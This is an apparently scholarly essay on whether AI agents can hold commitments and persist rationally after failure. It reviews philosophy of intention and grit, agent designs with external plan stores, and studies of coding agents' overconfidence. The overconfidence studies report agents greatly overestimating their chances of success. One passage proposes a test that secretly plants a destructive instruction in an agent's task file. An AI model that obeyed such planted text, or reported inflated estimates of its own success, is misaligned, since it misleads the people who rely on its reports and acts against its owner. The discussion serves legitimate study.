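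Williams's abstract, on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams*, calls the overall result "mixed". The page also lists *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, a joint paper which argues that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models. A mixed result fits poorly with the usual way of looking for mental states inside a model. As Friedman and Duede describe it, researchers list the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classify a representation only if it satisfies exactly one list. A state that has most of the listed features of an intention but lacks commitment gets no classification. Williams thinks reporting the partial match may be more informative than forcing a yes or a no.

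### Whether sampling can be choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no amount of such evidence would be enough. He thinks moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has only malfunctioned, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

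Keshet points out that the software picks tokens partly at random, so if two runs on the same prompt end differently, the cause is chance, not a decision. Always picking the most probable token would remove the chance without adding a decision. He extends this argument to reasoning models, which may generate several solutions and keep the most common one. In his view, this is still statistical selection, because the model never weighs the solutions against each other as reasons.

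Keshet is surely right that a random draw is not a choice, but the process may still involve a choice elsewhere. If, after the third failure, nearly all the probability lies on text that continues with the database, the draw has very little effect on the outcome, and the interesting question is what made the database so probable. Keshet allows that a physical process could give rise to states with meaning of their own, and that free will doesn't depend on an absence of causes. A description of the mechanism is therefore not enough to rule out commitment.

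The rest of Keshet's case relies on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols can't produce meaning without contact with the world. Like Shanahan's argument about belief, these have less force against an agent that can run a program. Keshet also describes training as if the model never learned from its own output. This is true of pretraining, but developers now also train models by rewarding their own successful attempts.

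Much of the disagreement is about how demanding the definition of "commitment" should be. Judging whether an agent is to blame for a false report may require everything Keshet lists, but explaining why it is still working on the database requires only the roles that Bratman describes. A system could play those roles without being a fit target for blame.

### Commitment as a capacity to adapt

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is also concerned with responsibility, but proposes a test that anyone can carry out without first knowing what is in an AI system's mind. He starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's point that a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. A person can be committed to doing something about climate change while admitting that she does too little, as long as she accepts criticism and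 is prepared to do better. A commitment also isn't a tendency to acquire such a tendency, since someone prone to drug addiction isn't thereby committed to taking drugs.

He argues that a commitment requires a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal. A system has this capacity if, when its constraints change, it still does as well as they allow, switching strategy where necessary. A constraint can be any material fact about the system that limits its performance, from the size of its memory to a lack of food. To test for the capacity, an experimenter picks a goal, adds or removes a constraint and watches what happens. For example, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may use an excellent rule of thumb for that depth. It fails the test if it is then allowed to look fifty moves ahead and keeps the same rule when a better one is available.

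We can then compare the strength of commitments. A vegan who gives in only when starving is more strongly committed than one who also gives in when refusing would be awkward, because the conditions under which the first gives in are a proper subset of those under which the second does. If one gave in only when starving and the other only when refusing would be awkward, the account wouldn't rank them.

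It can also separate a weak commitment from a commitment with an exception built in. Two vegans on a desert island eat meat to survive, and one thinks this is wrong while the other thinks veganism doesn't apply there. More willpower might change the first person's behavior but not the second's. Similarly, one coding agent may stop after three failures because the owner set a limit of three, and another because its context has filled up with error messages. Clearing out the messages should get the second agent working again, but not the first.

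To test the calendar agent, an experimenter could halve its context window and see whether it starts keeping notes, or make the full set of tests very slow and see whether it writes a small test of its own. Both experiments are practical, and they measure whether the agent changes its strategy when a constraint changes, which a count of attempts doesn't. The account is still hard to apply because it calls for the *best* strategy available under each constraint. Researchers can sometimes work that out for chess or mental arithmetic, but nobody knows the best way to repair an unfamiliar program. Fleig-Goldstein considers identifying the constraints the greatest challenge.

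It would be too quick to treat passing the test as sufficient for commitment, which is Fleig-Goldstein's claim.

The experimenter chooses the goal, and a capable agent may adapt skilfully to whatever goal its prompt contains. If the owner asked for a faster calendar today and a slower one tomorrow, the agent might pass both tests, which looks more like obedience than commitment. Fleig-Goldstein partly answers this by counting the text in a model's context window as one of its constraints. If the agent stops once someone deletes the instruction, its commitment is limited. By that measure, many agents may be only weakly committed, since they depend on a paragraph that the harness has to keep supplying.

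### Taking away the commitment store

Mohsen Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, moved commitment out of the model. In his agent, ordinary code keeps the official record of beliefs and plans, and the language model can only submit proposals. For example, the code accepts a proposal that clicking an object has a certain effect only if the model recorded a prediction before acting and the result matched it. The code also compiles a plan and keeps it in a commitment store, which the agent consults whether or not the model is attending to it.

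The agent played games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. Arjmandi ran it with and without the store and compared each step with the plan. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. The abandonment rate was 0.00 with the store and 1.00 without it. The rate stayed at 0.00 when Arjmandi switched off a different component, one that kept each goal linked to its object. Arjmandi concludes that goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, covers at least two failures that need different repairs: losing the goal, and losing track of what the goal is about.

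These figures come from only three runs of each version, all on one game. In one of the three runs without the store, the system never produced a plan to compare with, so the 1.00 comes from two runs. A run could contain up to 394 scored steps, but steps in the same run aren't independent, and Arjmandi reports large differences between runs with identical settings. Across all 52 runs in the project, neither the full agent nor any of the simpler versions completed a level.

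It is also unclear what the agent without the store abandoned, since it had no plan. Arjmandi's code worked out what the full system would have planned but didn't show this to the agent. The agent therefore scored 1.00 for not following a plan it had never seen, while the full agent had code to keep it following its plan. This shows that the model didn't reproduce the plan unaided, not that a model loses a plan it has adopted. A better test would show both agents the plan at the start and then withhold it from one.

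The agent without the store may even have been following some other plan consistently. Finding out would require a way to identify its goals, and no established method exists, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They propose combining evidence from the agent's behaviour with evidence from inside the model. For an agent crossing a grid towards a target, they compare its moves with the best possible ones and examine the model's internal representations.

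### An intention with a checkable end

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, give the model a larger part in forming the commitment. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and BDI designs derive from Bratman's theory. The paper's agent, built at the University of Utah, answers questions such as how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace.

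The language model first extracts beliefs and a desire from the question. It then turns the desire into an intention, a structured record that contains the goal, the values still to find and a condition for success. Next it looks for a suitable plan in a library of earlier plans or writes a new one. The harness code keeps the agent working on the intention by running the steps and checking each result. If a step fails, the agent makes another plan. The agent continues until it meets the condition or reaches a maximum number of cycles.

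In the Kipchoge example, the intention counts as satisfied when a value called "final_answer" is known. Code can check this easily, and the model can't pass the check just by claiming success. But the check only establishes that an answer exists. If the agent looked up the wrong distance to the Moon, it would still have a final answer, and the intention would count as satisfied. A false belief in success also releases Cohen and Levesque's agent from its commitment, but here the mistake is built into the rule. Testing whether the answer is correct would be safer, though for many questions nobody can write such a test without already knowing the answer.

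Lawton and colleagues tested the agent, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, on 53 of the easier questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It answered five correctly (9.4%) in a single pass, and starting with a library of plans from earlier runs did not change the score. When it could try each question several times and revise its plans after wrong answers, it got seven (13.2%) right in at least one round. Lawton and colleagues identify unreliable web search and poor tool use as the main bottleneck, so the scores are little evidence of whether explicit intentions help.

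### Whether the store is the agent's own

In both designs, a record outside the model keeps the agent on course. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there instead of recalling it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the address even before he looks, because he always carries the notebook, routinely consults it and trusts it.

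The same reasoning could apply to an agent's plans. Suppose the coding agent writes "find where the stored dates go wrong" in a task file, and the harness shows it the file at every step. The entry settles what the agent is doing, prompts it to look for ways to do it, and leads it to turn down other work, which are the roles Bratman gives to intentions. People also depend on diaries and lists to carry out their decisions. Fleig-Goldstein observes that someone multiplying large numbers can solve many more problems with scratch paper while using the same method, and nobody would say the paper did the multiplying. If only internal states counted, an agent whose model has fixed weights could have no lasting commitment to this particular repair, whatever the agent did.

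On the other side, Otto reads his notebook, and he can doubt an entry or cross it out. Arjmandi designed his store to work independently of the model's attention, so it is more like a time lock that keeps a safe shut whatever the manager now thinks. It would be odd to credit the manager with resolve. Other people can also write in an agent's files, and a model that takes over halfway through the repair would find it hard to tell the plan from an instruction.

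Part of this dispute depends on whether "the agent" means the whole system or one instance of the model. If it means the whole system, the store is already inside the agent and the comparison with Otto is unnecessary. If it means one instance, the store is outside the agent, and the instance has to adopt the plan in some way for the commitment to be its own. In either case, a stored plan that nothing can revise for a good reason is hard to distinguish from a retry rule.

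The calendar's owner could check this directly. If she scraps the program, an agent that uses its file as Otto uses his notebook will delete the entry. She could also secretly add to the file an instruction to delete every meeting before March. An agent committed to the repair should notice that this doesn't fit the job and ask about it. If it deletes the meetings, it has been treating the file as a list of orders.

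## When it is rational to keep trying after failure

Cohen and Levesque's logic lets an agent drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, but three failed repairs rarely prove that a repair is impossible and only make success look less likely. Whether the agent should carry on depends on how far its confidence ought to fall and how much confidence another attempt requires. Philosophers have mostly discussed this under the name of grit, for people with long, difficult projects such as writing a novel or finishing a doctorate.

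### Why perseverance can look irrational

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) use "grit" for whatever makes one person persevere where another with the same talent, opportunities and luck gives up. Willpower is part of it, but a novelist who skips a day's writing out of weakness can start again the next day, and one who never feels tempted to skip may still decide to stop for good. Morton and Paul think people often quit because they no longer expect more effort to bring success. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker using a spatial reasoning test on which men usually outscore women. The gap disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, so doubt could no longer lead them to skip any.

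The importance of confidence creates a puzzle, which has four premises:

- Setbacks are evidence that one is likely to fail.
- A rational agent becomes less confident of success when it receives such evidence.
- Lower confidence can make switching to something else the better choice.
- Without a good deal of luck, only those who continue through setbacks reach difficult goals.

Together, these claims suggest that a rational person will rarely achieve anything hard. Morton and Paul defend the claim about evidence by pointing out that although most successful novelists were rejected first, far more people are rejected and never succeed. A rejection is therefore evidence, though not proof, that a writer will fail.

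A loss of confidence can justify switching goals. In a hypothetical example, a student values a doctorate at 100 and a legal career at 70. She has a 90% chance of making it in law, so law has an expected value of 63. While she is 80% confident that she will finish the doctorate, it has an expected value of 80 and she should stay. If a poor grade and some missed deadlines lower her confidence to 60%, the doctorate's expected value falls to 60 and she should leave, even though she still values the doctorate more.

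The student would not have this problem if she cared only about the doctorate or had no other options. Morton and Paul want to explain the more common case, in which a person has several good options, sees the evidence clearly and still reasonably carries on. Some philosophers hold that committing to a goal adds to the value of pursuing it, for example because reconsidering takes time and effort. This added value could decide between two equally good careers, but it gives someone who has begun to despair little extra reason to continue. If commitment adds 5 to the value of the student's doctorate, the credence in success below which she should switch falls only from 0.63 to 0.60.

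### Not reconsidering, having faith, not predicting

Bratman's claim that intentions resist reconsideration suggests the student settled whether to pursue a doctorate when she enrolled and shouldn't reopen the question after a bad term. Morton and Paul reply that quitting is often right, so people need to stay alert to reasons for it. Bratman himself thinks people should reconsider a plan when the world differs in relevant ways from what they expected. The student knew a doctorate would be hard, but she has now learned how hard it is and in what ways. If she never reconsidered, she couldn't tell a reasonable risk from a hopeless one.

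Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, asks how faith could rationally resist new evidence. Buchak answers that faith involves a commitment to act on a claim even when evidence turns up against it, and that such commitments let people complete long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon. In Morton and Paul's summary, the commitment is rational only if the person has a high credence in the claim, the contrary evidence is not conclusive, and committing has a higher expected value than the person's other options, adjusted for their attitude to risk.

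Morton and Paul object that nobody can make this calculation properly at the start of a long project, because many of the project's downsides are still unknown. They also object to the refusal to look for contrary evidence, since a writer who never asks for criticism won't find out what to improve. A defender of faith could reply that the writer may use criticism to improve her book without using it to decide whether to go on. That seems possible, but it doesn't deal with the unforeseen downsides, which may make going on a mistake.

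The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* that a sincere resolution includes the belief that one will carry it out. He defines something as up to us if and only if we won't fail at it as long as we try and keep trying. If finishing a marathon is up to a runner in this sense, he thinks she should settle whether she will finish by considering her reasons for running it. She may use the number of people who drop out to decide how to train, but not to predict that she will drop out too.

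Morton and Paul answer that people who need grit almost never know that their project meets this definition. A strong student with full funding doesn't know whether effort alone will get her a doctorate, and each unexpected obstacle is evidence about whether it will. Her uncertainty doesn't make her commitment insincere. She may have turned down a well-paid job and moved across the country to live on a small stipend.

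### A higher threshold for losing confidence

Morton and Paul's own solution concerns a person's "evidential threshold", which is how much evidence she rationally needs before she changes her mind. The threshold varies with the situation. Someone who cares a lot whether the bank is open will want better evidence than someone who is only mildly curious. An evidential policy is the habit of thought, usually unnoticed, that sets the threshold.

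Their argument relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response. One reason to accept it is that people can reasonably differ in how they weigh avoiding errors against discovering important truths. Predictions about a long project leave plenty of room for such differences, because statistics about other people don't settle what will happen to one person, and someone who lacks an ability now may gain it with practice. Concern for accuracy therefore rules out some ways of weighing evidence but leaves more than one that is rational.

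A person can then choose among the remaining policies on practical grounds. Someone committed to a hard goal has to decide whether to continue, and even a temporary belief that she will fail could make her quit. She therefore has a reason, which an impartial observer lacks, to adopt a policy that protects her from premature despair. If she needs stronger evidence than the observer does before she loses confidence in her success, she has what Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience. She still judges her chances on the evidence alone, and the usefulness of staying confident affects only how much evidence she requires.

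A student choosing between English, physics and political science can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade. But once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't convince her that she lacks the ability.

She still has to take the bad exam seriously. She should change how she studies and keep track of further results, because once enough of them are bad, her confidence should drop sharply. Morton and Paul differ here from Richard Holton, who thinks people may sometimes ignore new evidence to keep their beliefs stable.

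A high threshold also makes her slower to respond to good news. Morton and Paul think this does little harm, since someone who slightly underrates her chances will at worst work harder than she needs to, while an overconfident person may practise too little.

The account doesn't justify delusion. Suppose an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and always failed, resolves to become a world-class middle-distance runner. Her resolution raises her threshold only for new evidence, and what she already knew ruled out success even by the higher standard. Morton and Paul criticise popular writing on grit for implying that optimism is justified whenever it is useful. Deluded people occasionally succeed, but one success doesn't show that the person reasoned well, because many others with similar evidence fail.

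### When to stop: an illustration

An invented example shows how two rational agents could stop at different times. A method either works, in which case each attempt has a 20% chance of success, or never works. An attempt costs 10 and a success is worth 100. If c is the agent's credence that the method works, the expected gain from another attempt is

0.2 × c × 100 − 10 = 20c − 10,

which is positive only if c is above 0.5. Below that level, the agent can't justify another attempt by what it might learn, because a failure would lower its credence further and a success would end the task.

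An attempt fails with probability 1 if the method never works and 0.8 if it can work, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.8. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. After six failures its odds are 4 × 0.8⁶, or about 1.05 to 1, and its credence is 0.51, so a seventh attempt is just worth making. After the seventh failure its credence is 0.46 and it should stop. An agent that starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, has a credence of 0.55 after nine failures and 0.49 after ten, so it should stop after the tenth.

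If the initial evidence permits either credence, both agents are rational. The more persistent one loses 100 instead of 70 if the method never works. But a working method fails seven times in a row about 21% of the time and ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so the persistent agent is about half as likely to abandon a method that works.

The example simplifies Morton and Paul's view by modeling permissible differences in starting credence. Both agents lower their credence by the same rule after every failure, but on the threshold view, commitment changes how an agent responds to later evidence. A closer model would be an agent that starts at 0.8 and stays there until the failures are at least ten times as likely if the method never works as they would be if it does. That happens at the eleventh failure, when its credence falls in one step to 0.26.

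This agent makes four more attempts than the agent that started at 0.8 and updated each time. Given its own starting credence and Bayes' rule, those four attempts have an expected loss of about 8. So the threshold view is hard to defend for an agent whose credences should always follow Bayes' rule. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view in terms of plain belief, and suggest that anyone who thinks it fails for credences could conclude that people need beliefs as well as credences. Real projects also allow more latitude than this example, because nobody knows the exact chance that a sound method will fail, and reasonable people can disagree about how much evidence a failure provides.

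Stopping in this example means giving up a method, which may not mean giving up the goal.

### When failure is expensive

Morton and Paul doubt that a high threshold suits everyone. A poor student who stays in a class and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student might just retake the class. Poor people's circumstances are also often less predictable, so their initial estimates of their chances of success may be less reliable. Morton and Paul suggest that people in severe scarcity may do better to stay highly sensitive to signs of failure even after they commit to a goal.

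Morton and Paul repeat an anecdote that the psychologist Claude Steele heard from a colleague, about an organic chemistry course at Princeton that students need for medical school. Advisers encouraged struggling students to stop taking the course for a grade and complete it another way. Most white and Asian students agreed, but Black students more often refused, and many got low grades that damaged their chances. Morton and Paul also cite research on "John Henryism", in which people who combine a strong drive to succeed with constant stress from poverty or discrimination have worse health, including higher rates of high blood pressure. They say firm conclusions need more research, and find it distressing that the same perseverance could be rational for a privileged person and irrational for a poor one.

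Scarcity may matter mainly because it raises the cost of each attempt. In the worked example, if an attempt costs 15 instead of 10, continuing is worthwhile only while the credence is above 0.75, so the agent that starts at 0.8 should stop after its second failure, even though it treats the evidence exactly as before. Morton and Paul's point about unreliable initial estimates does concern the evidence, since a person who knows that her first estimate was unreliable has reason to give it up sooner.

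### Whether success is up to the agent

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) agrees that gritty people resist losing confidence, but thinks that Morton and Paul justify this in the wrong way. He compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot. Even if their odds are similar and both give up a lot to keep trying, the student may well be rational, while the gambler seems not to be. Marušić attributes this difference to the student's influence over whether the journal accepts her paper, whereas the gambler can do nothing to affect the result once the coin is in the slot.

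Morton and Paul could reply that the gambler's evidence doesn't allow for optimism. A slot machine's odds are fixed, while the student's prospects are uncertain, partly because she may get better at her work. This partly explains the difference without mentioning freedom. But the student's prospects can improve largely because of what she does, which is close to Marušić's view.

Marušić also argues that commitment should not be what raises the threshold. A student who thinks her chances in physics are poor gets no reason to think them better by committing to physics. Morton and Paul accept this point about the student, so they apply the higher threshold only to evidence that arrives after the commitment. Marušić objects that this gives a person more room to be rationally gritty the less she thinks about a project before committing to it.

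The best reply is probably that even careful people can't foresee everything in a long project, so careful thought leaves less room for grit, but still some. This doesn't help someone who foresaw a setback, such as six rejections, and decided in advance that it would show she had little chance. If commitment now allows her to read them more hopefully, she has changed her standard without learning anything that bears on her chances.

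Marušić's other objection is about how a gritty person can understand herself. Suppose a guidance counsellor asks a student why she will succeed where many others have failed. On Morton and Paul's account, she is justified partly because a hopeful policy is useful to someone with her commitment, but she can't offer that as evidence of her chances. She could say that the evidence is inconclusive and that her reading of it is reasonable. If the counsellor then asks why she chose the hopeful reading, she has to mention her commitment to answer honestly, and doing so may weaken her trust in that reading.

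On Marušić's own view, a gritty person treats what will happen as a practical question to the extent that it is up to her. She sees setbacks as signs of difficulty and looks for creative ways round them, without using them to predict failure. This describes well how someone can persist without merely repeating the same attempt, but it helps less in deciding when to stop. Whether a difficulty is worth facing depends on how likely one is to overcome it, and Marušić admits that it is hard to say precisely how someone can keep the evidence in view without treating it as evidence.

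### Grit and addiction

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, argues that people in some desperate situations need more epistemic resilience. Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgement, and Radoilska treats addiction as a form of it. She uses three fictional case histories, informed by a psychiatrist's long clinical practice. In one, a retired executive, Mr Miller, does well for six months on medication for alcohol dependence. He stops taking it to enjoy his retirement party, drinks there, relapses and begins to talk about suicide.

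People like Mr Miller have few inner resources because their own record counts against them. Morton and Paul's remarks about scarcity therefore seem to imply that such people should need little evidence of failure before giving up. Radoilska thinks this would deepen their despair. In her view, they already treat each lapse as nearly conclusive, and they judge it as if they had failed at an easy task, such as not drinking when one isn't dependent on alcohol, when their task is much harder. Constantly watching for signs that one should give up also makes it hard to try wholeheartedly.

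Morton and Paul could reply that they say only that a low threshold may be better in severe scarcity, and that they don't tell anyone to abandon difficult goals. Radoilska also assumes that the low threshold applies only to bad news. Morton and Paul say that a high threshold also makes people slower to respond to good news, so a low one should make Mr Miller quicker to take encouragement from six good months. His relapse even fits the opposite diagnosis, since he stopped his medication against his psychiatrist's advice, convinced that drinking would no longer be a problem.

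It may also be rational for him to keep trying at very low confidence, because the alternative is so bad. If success in the worked example were worth 1,000 instead of 100, another attempt would be worthwhile at any credence above 0.05. An agent in that position has little need to be shielded from bad news to continue.

Radoilska's point about wholehearted effort is harder to answer. The worked example assumes that a working method has a 20% chance of success whatever the agent believes. If doubt made the agent try less hard and brought the chance below 10%, no attempt would be worth making with the example's original values. Morton and Paul doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs explain much about grit, because believing that one will succeed is rarely enough to make it happen. But belief can still raise the chance of success, and in addiction that may matter a great deal.

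### Persisting on hope

A person might also keep going while being no more confident than someone who quits. Morton and Paul consider the proposal that gritty people believe what the evidence supports but act on a separate attitude of hope or acceptance. When being wrong would have serious consequences, they argue, this is like climbing a ladder on the assumption that it is sound while believing that it isn't. They think hope makes most sense for people without good alternatives, such as prisoners and the seriously ill.

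*Hope as a Source of Grit* (Rioux, 2022) describes two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have each been rejected six times. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Gabriel keeps revising and submitting while Jules looks for other work. Rioux suggests that Gabriel attends more to how good success would be than to how improbable it is, and so gives more weight to the chance of a very good outcome than to the safety of an option that will probably go fairly well. On Buchak's decision theory, rational people can weigh risks differently, so both men can be rational.

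An agent like Gabriel might keep trying in the worked example with a credence below 0.5. Its persistence would look the same as that of an agent with an unusually high credence, so we couldn't tell them apart by counting attempts. Morton and Paul grant that risk tolerance can describe gritty behaviour, but they think it leaves the psychology unexplained. They also point out that people who generally avoid risk can be gritty.

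### A mathematical model of grit

*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) expresses parts of Morton and Paul's account mathematically. A shorter version appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The paper's "agents" are abstract decision-makers, and its examples are students and people starting businesses, not AI systems.

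An agent has a fixed amount of time, T, to divide between two options. The stable option always pays 1 per unit of time. The striving option pays nothing until the agent has spent an unknown time θ on it, after which its payment rate rises steadily with slope α. The agent guesses the slope, and Blum and colleagues call an agent "α̃-gritty" if its guess is α̃, so a higher guess means more grit. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses the same model and notes that a striving option with a flat payment would make the problem trivial, because the agent could take the stable option throughout.

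Switching back and forth brings no benefit, so a strategy consists of striving first and then changing to the stable option for good if no reward has appeared. The agent chooses when to switch by its competitive ratio, which is the reward it gets divided by the most it could have got with perfect hindsight. If it switches at time s and striving hasn't paid, it earns T − s. With hindsight, it might have earned T by taking the stable option throughout. If striving would have started to pay just after it quit, it might have earned (α̃/2)(T − s)². The agent picks the s that makes these two regrets equal:

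s = T − √(2T/α̃)

In an invented case, T is 100 and the true slope is 2. A cautious agent guesses a slope of 0.5 and quits at 80, an accurate one guesses 2 and quits at 90, and a very gritty one guesses 8 and quits at 95. Their total rewards depend on when striving starts to produce rewards.

| Striving starts to pay at | Cautious agent | Accurate agent | Very gritty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
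| 85 | 20 | 225 | 225 |
| 92 | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| 97 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Extra grit helps if it keeps the agent going until the rewards begin. Otherwise it takes up time that the agent could have used on the stable option. When striving yields rewards only from 92, the cautious agent even does better than the accurate one. Its low estimate of striving was correct, but it came from underestimating the slope, when striving was actually a poor choice because of the delay.

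Blum and colleagues also consider agents for whom striving costs 1 per unit of time and who can't go into debt. If T is 200 and the slope is 1, an agent without savings spends half its time earning enough to cover these costs, so when it quits at 180 it has strived for only 90 units of time. If a benefactor repays its costs, the agent also quits at 180 but has strived the whole time. In both cases, it can still earn 20 from the stable option. Support therefore doubles the time spent striving without reducing this fallback reward, as more grit would have done. This agrees with Morton and Paul's worry about urging poor students to be grittier, although the model leaves out what the support costs the benefactor.

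In Blum and colleagues' main model, the gritty agent is optimistic about how quickly rewards will grow once they start, not about whether they will ever come, and time spent without reward doesn't change its guess. It would behave the same way if someone had set a timer for it. The model shows when patience is worthwhile, but it doesn't include a level of confidence in success that could fall or hold steady after a failure. Blum and colleagues therefore go too far, for this model, in saying that the time at which an agent switches corresponds exactly to Morton and Paul's evidential threshold.

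The 2025 version adds a model in which each agent starts with probabilities for when striving will begin to bring rewards, including the possibility that it never will. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step without reward. At each step it compares the expected reward from striving once more with the certain reward from switching. Blum and colleagues found that agents whose initial probabilities were more spread out kept striving for longer, though the effect levelled off.

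In this version, failure changes belief, and agents with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether to go on. But they all respond to failure by the same rule and differ only in their starting probabilities, as in the worked example. Morton and Paul's threshold rises when a person commits herself. A model of this would need an agent that loses less confidence from the same failure after committing to a project than before.

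## Whether agents can judge their chances of success

After three failed repairs, the coding agent in the calendar case needs to estimate the chance that another edit to the time-zone function will work, and its own chance of fixing the calendar by any method. Those two estimates should largely decide whether it edits again, changes method or reports failure. An agent that puts all its chances at 90%, whatever happens, will keep editing until the harness stops it, which is sensible given those estimates.

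### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of its chances of success can be bad in two ways. They are badly calibrated if they don't match how often it succeeds, and they discriminate badly if they aren't higher for tasks it will complete than for tasks it will fail.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten repairs and succeed at four. The first gives every repair a 40% chance of success. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing between repairs. The second gives a 95% chance to each of the four repairs that succeed and 85% to each of the six that fail. Its average estimate of 89% is 49 percentage points too high, but it ranks every success above every failure.

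The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The cautious agent scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the confident agent scores 1. A common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between estimate and success rate across groups of similar estimates. It is 0 for the cautious agent and 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53 for the confident one.

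If a repair is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 50%, the cautious agent attempts none of the ten and the confident agent attempts all of them. Someone who knows the confident agent's record can correct for its overconfidence by treating any estimate below 90% as a prediction of failure. Nobody can correct the cautious agent's estimates this way, because they are all alike.

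### Estimates before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 35%, 22% and 27% of the repairs, respectively. A separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this assessor could read the program and the request but couldn't run or change any code. During the work, it read the record at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished edit. In a second version of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

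The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Before the work | Ordinary review | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 points, 0.62 | 39 points, 0.58 | 26 points, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 points, 0.53 | 55 points, 0.51 | 40 points, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 points, 0.64 | 34 points, 0.55 | 20 points, 0.64 |

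In the ordinary review, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 77%, but the actual success rate was 22%. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard repairs. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%. An agent that acted on such estimates would often continue a repair that was going to fail and seldom abandon one that was going to succeed.

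All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible edit distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one repair to a web browser, the early assessor estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting might be impossible to find without outside documentation. The reviewer, given a tidy edit, estimated 82%, but the edit failed.

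The differences are small, and none is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 for estimates made before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 for those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues consider it suggestive that the difference has the same direction in all three models, but the models worked on the same 100 tasks, so the results aren't independent. The intervals also extend down to about 0.5, so even the early estimates may have been no better than guessing.

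Looking for bugs made every model less overconfident, but this helps an agent decide when to stop only if the assessor's estimates fall more for wrong edits than for correct ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart, and rescaling its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that they detected real faults, though again neither result is significant. In one failed repair, a one-line edit added a field to a library catalogue's search, and an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

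Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38. A harness that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply would therefore have ended many good repairs. Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

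### Asking the agent that is doing the work

An assessor who reads the record of a repair may judge it differently from the agent making the repair. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent for an estimate after every tool call, on 499 repairs from an easier benchmark. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on repairs they would fail. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, lost confidence. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether doing the work makes an agent more hopeful than reading about it.

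In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also questioned agents as they worked, asking five open-weight models to report their confidence at every step on research questions that mostly required long web searches. At the last step, these reports distinguished success from failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither the reports nor any other signal the researchers tried scored above 0.60.

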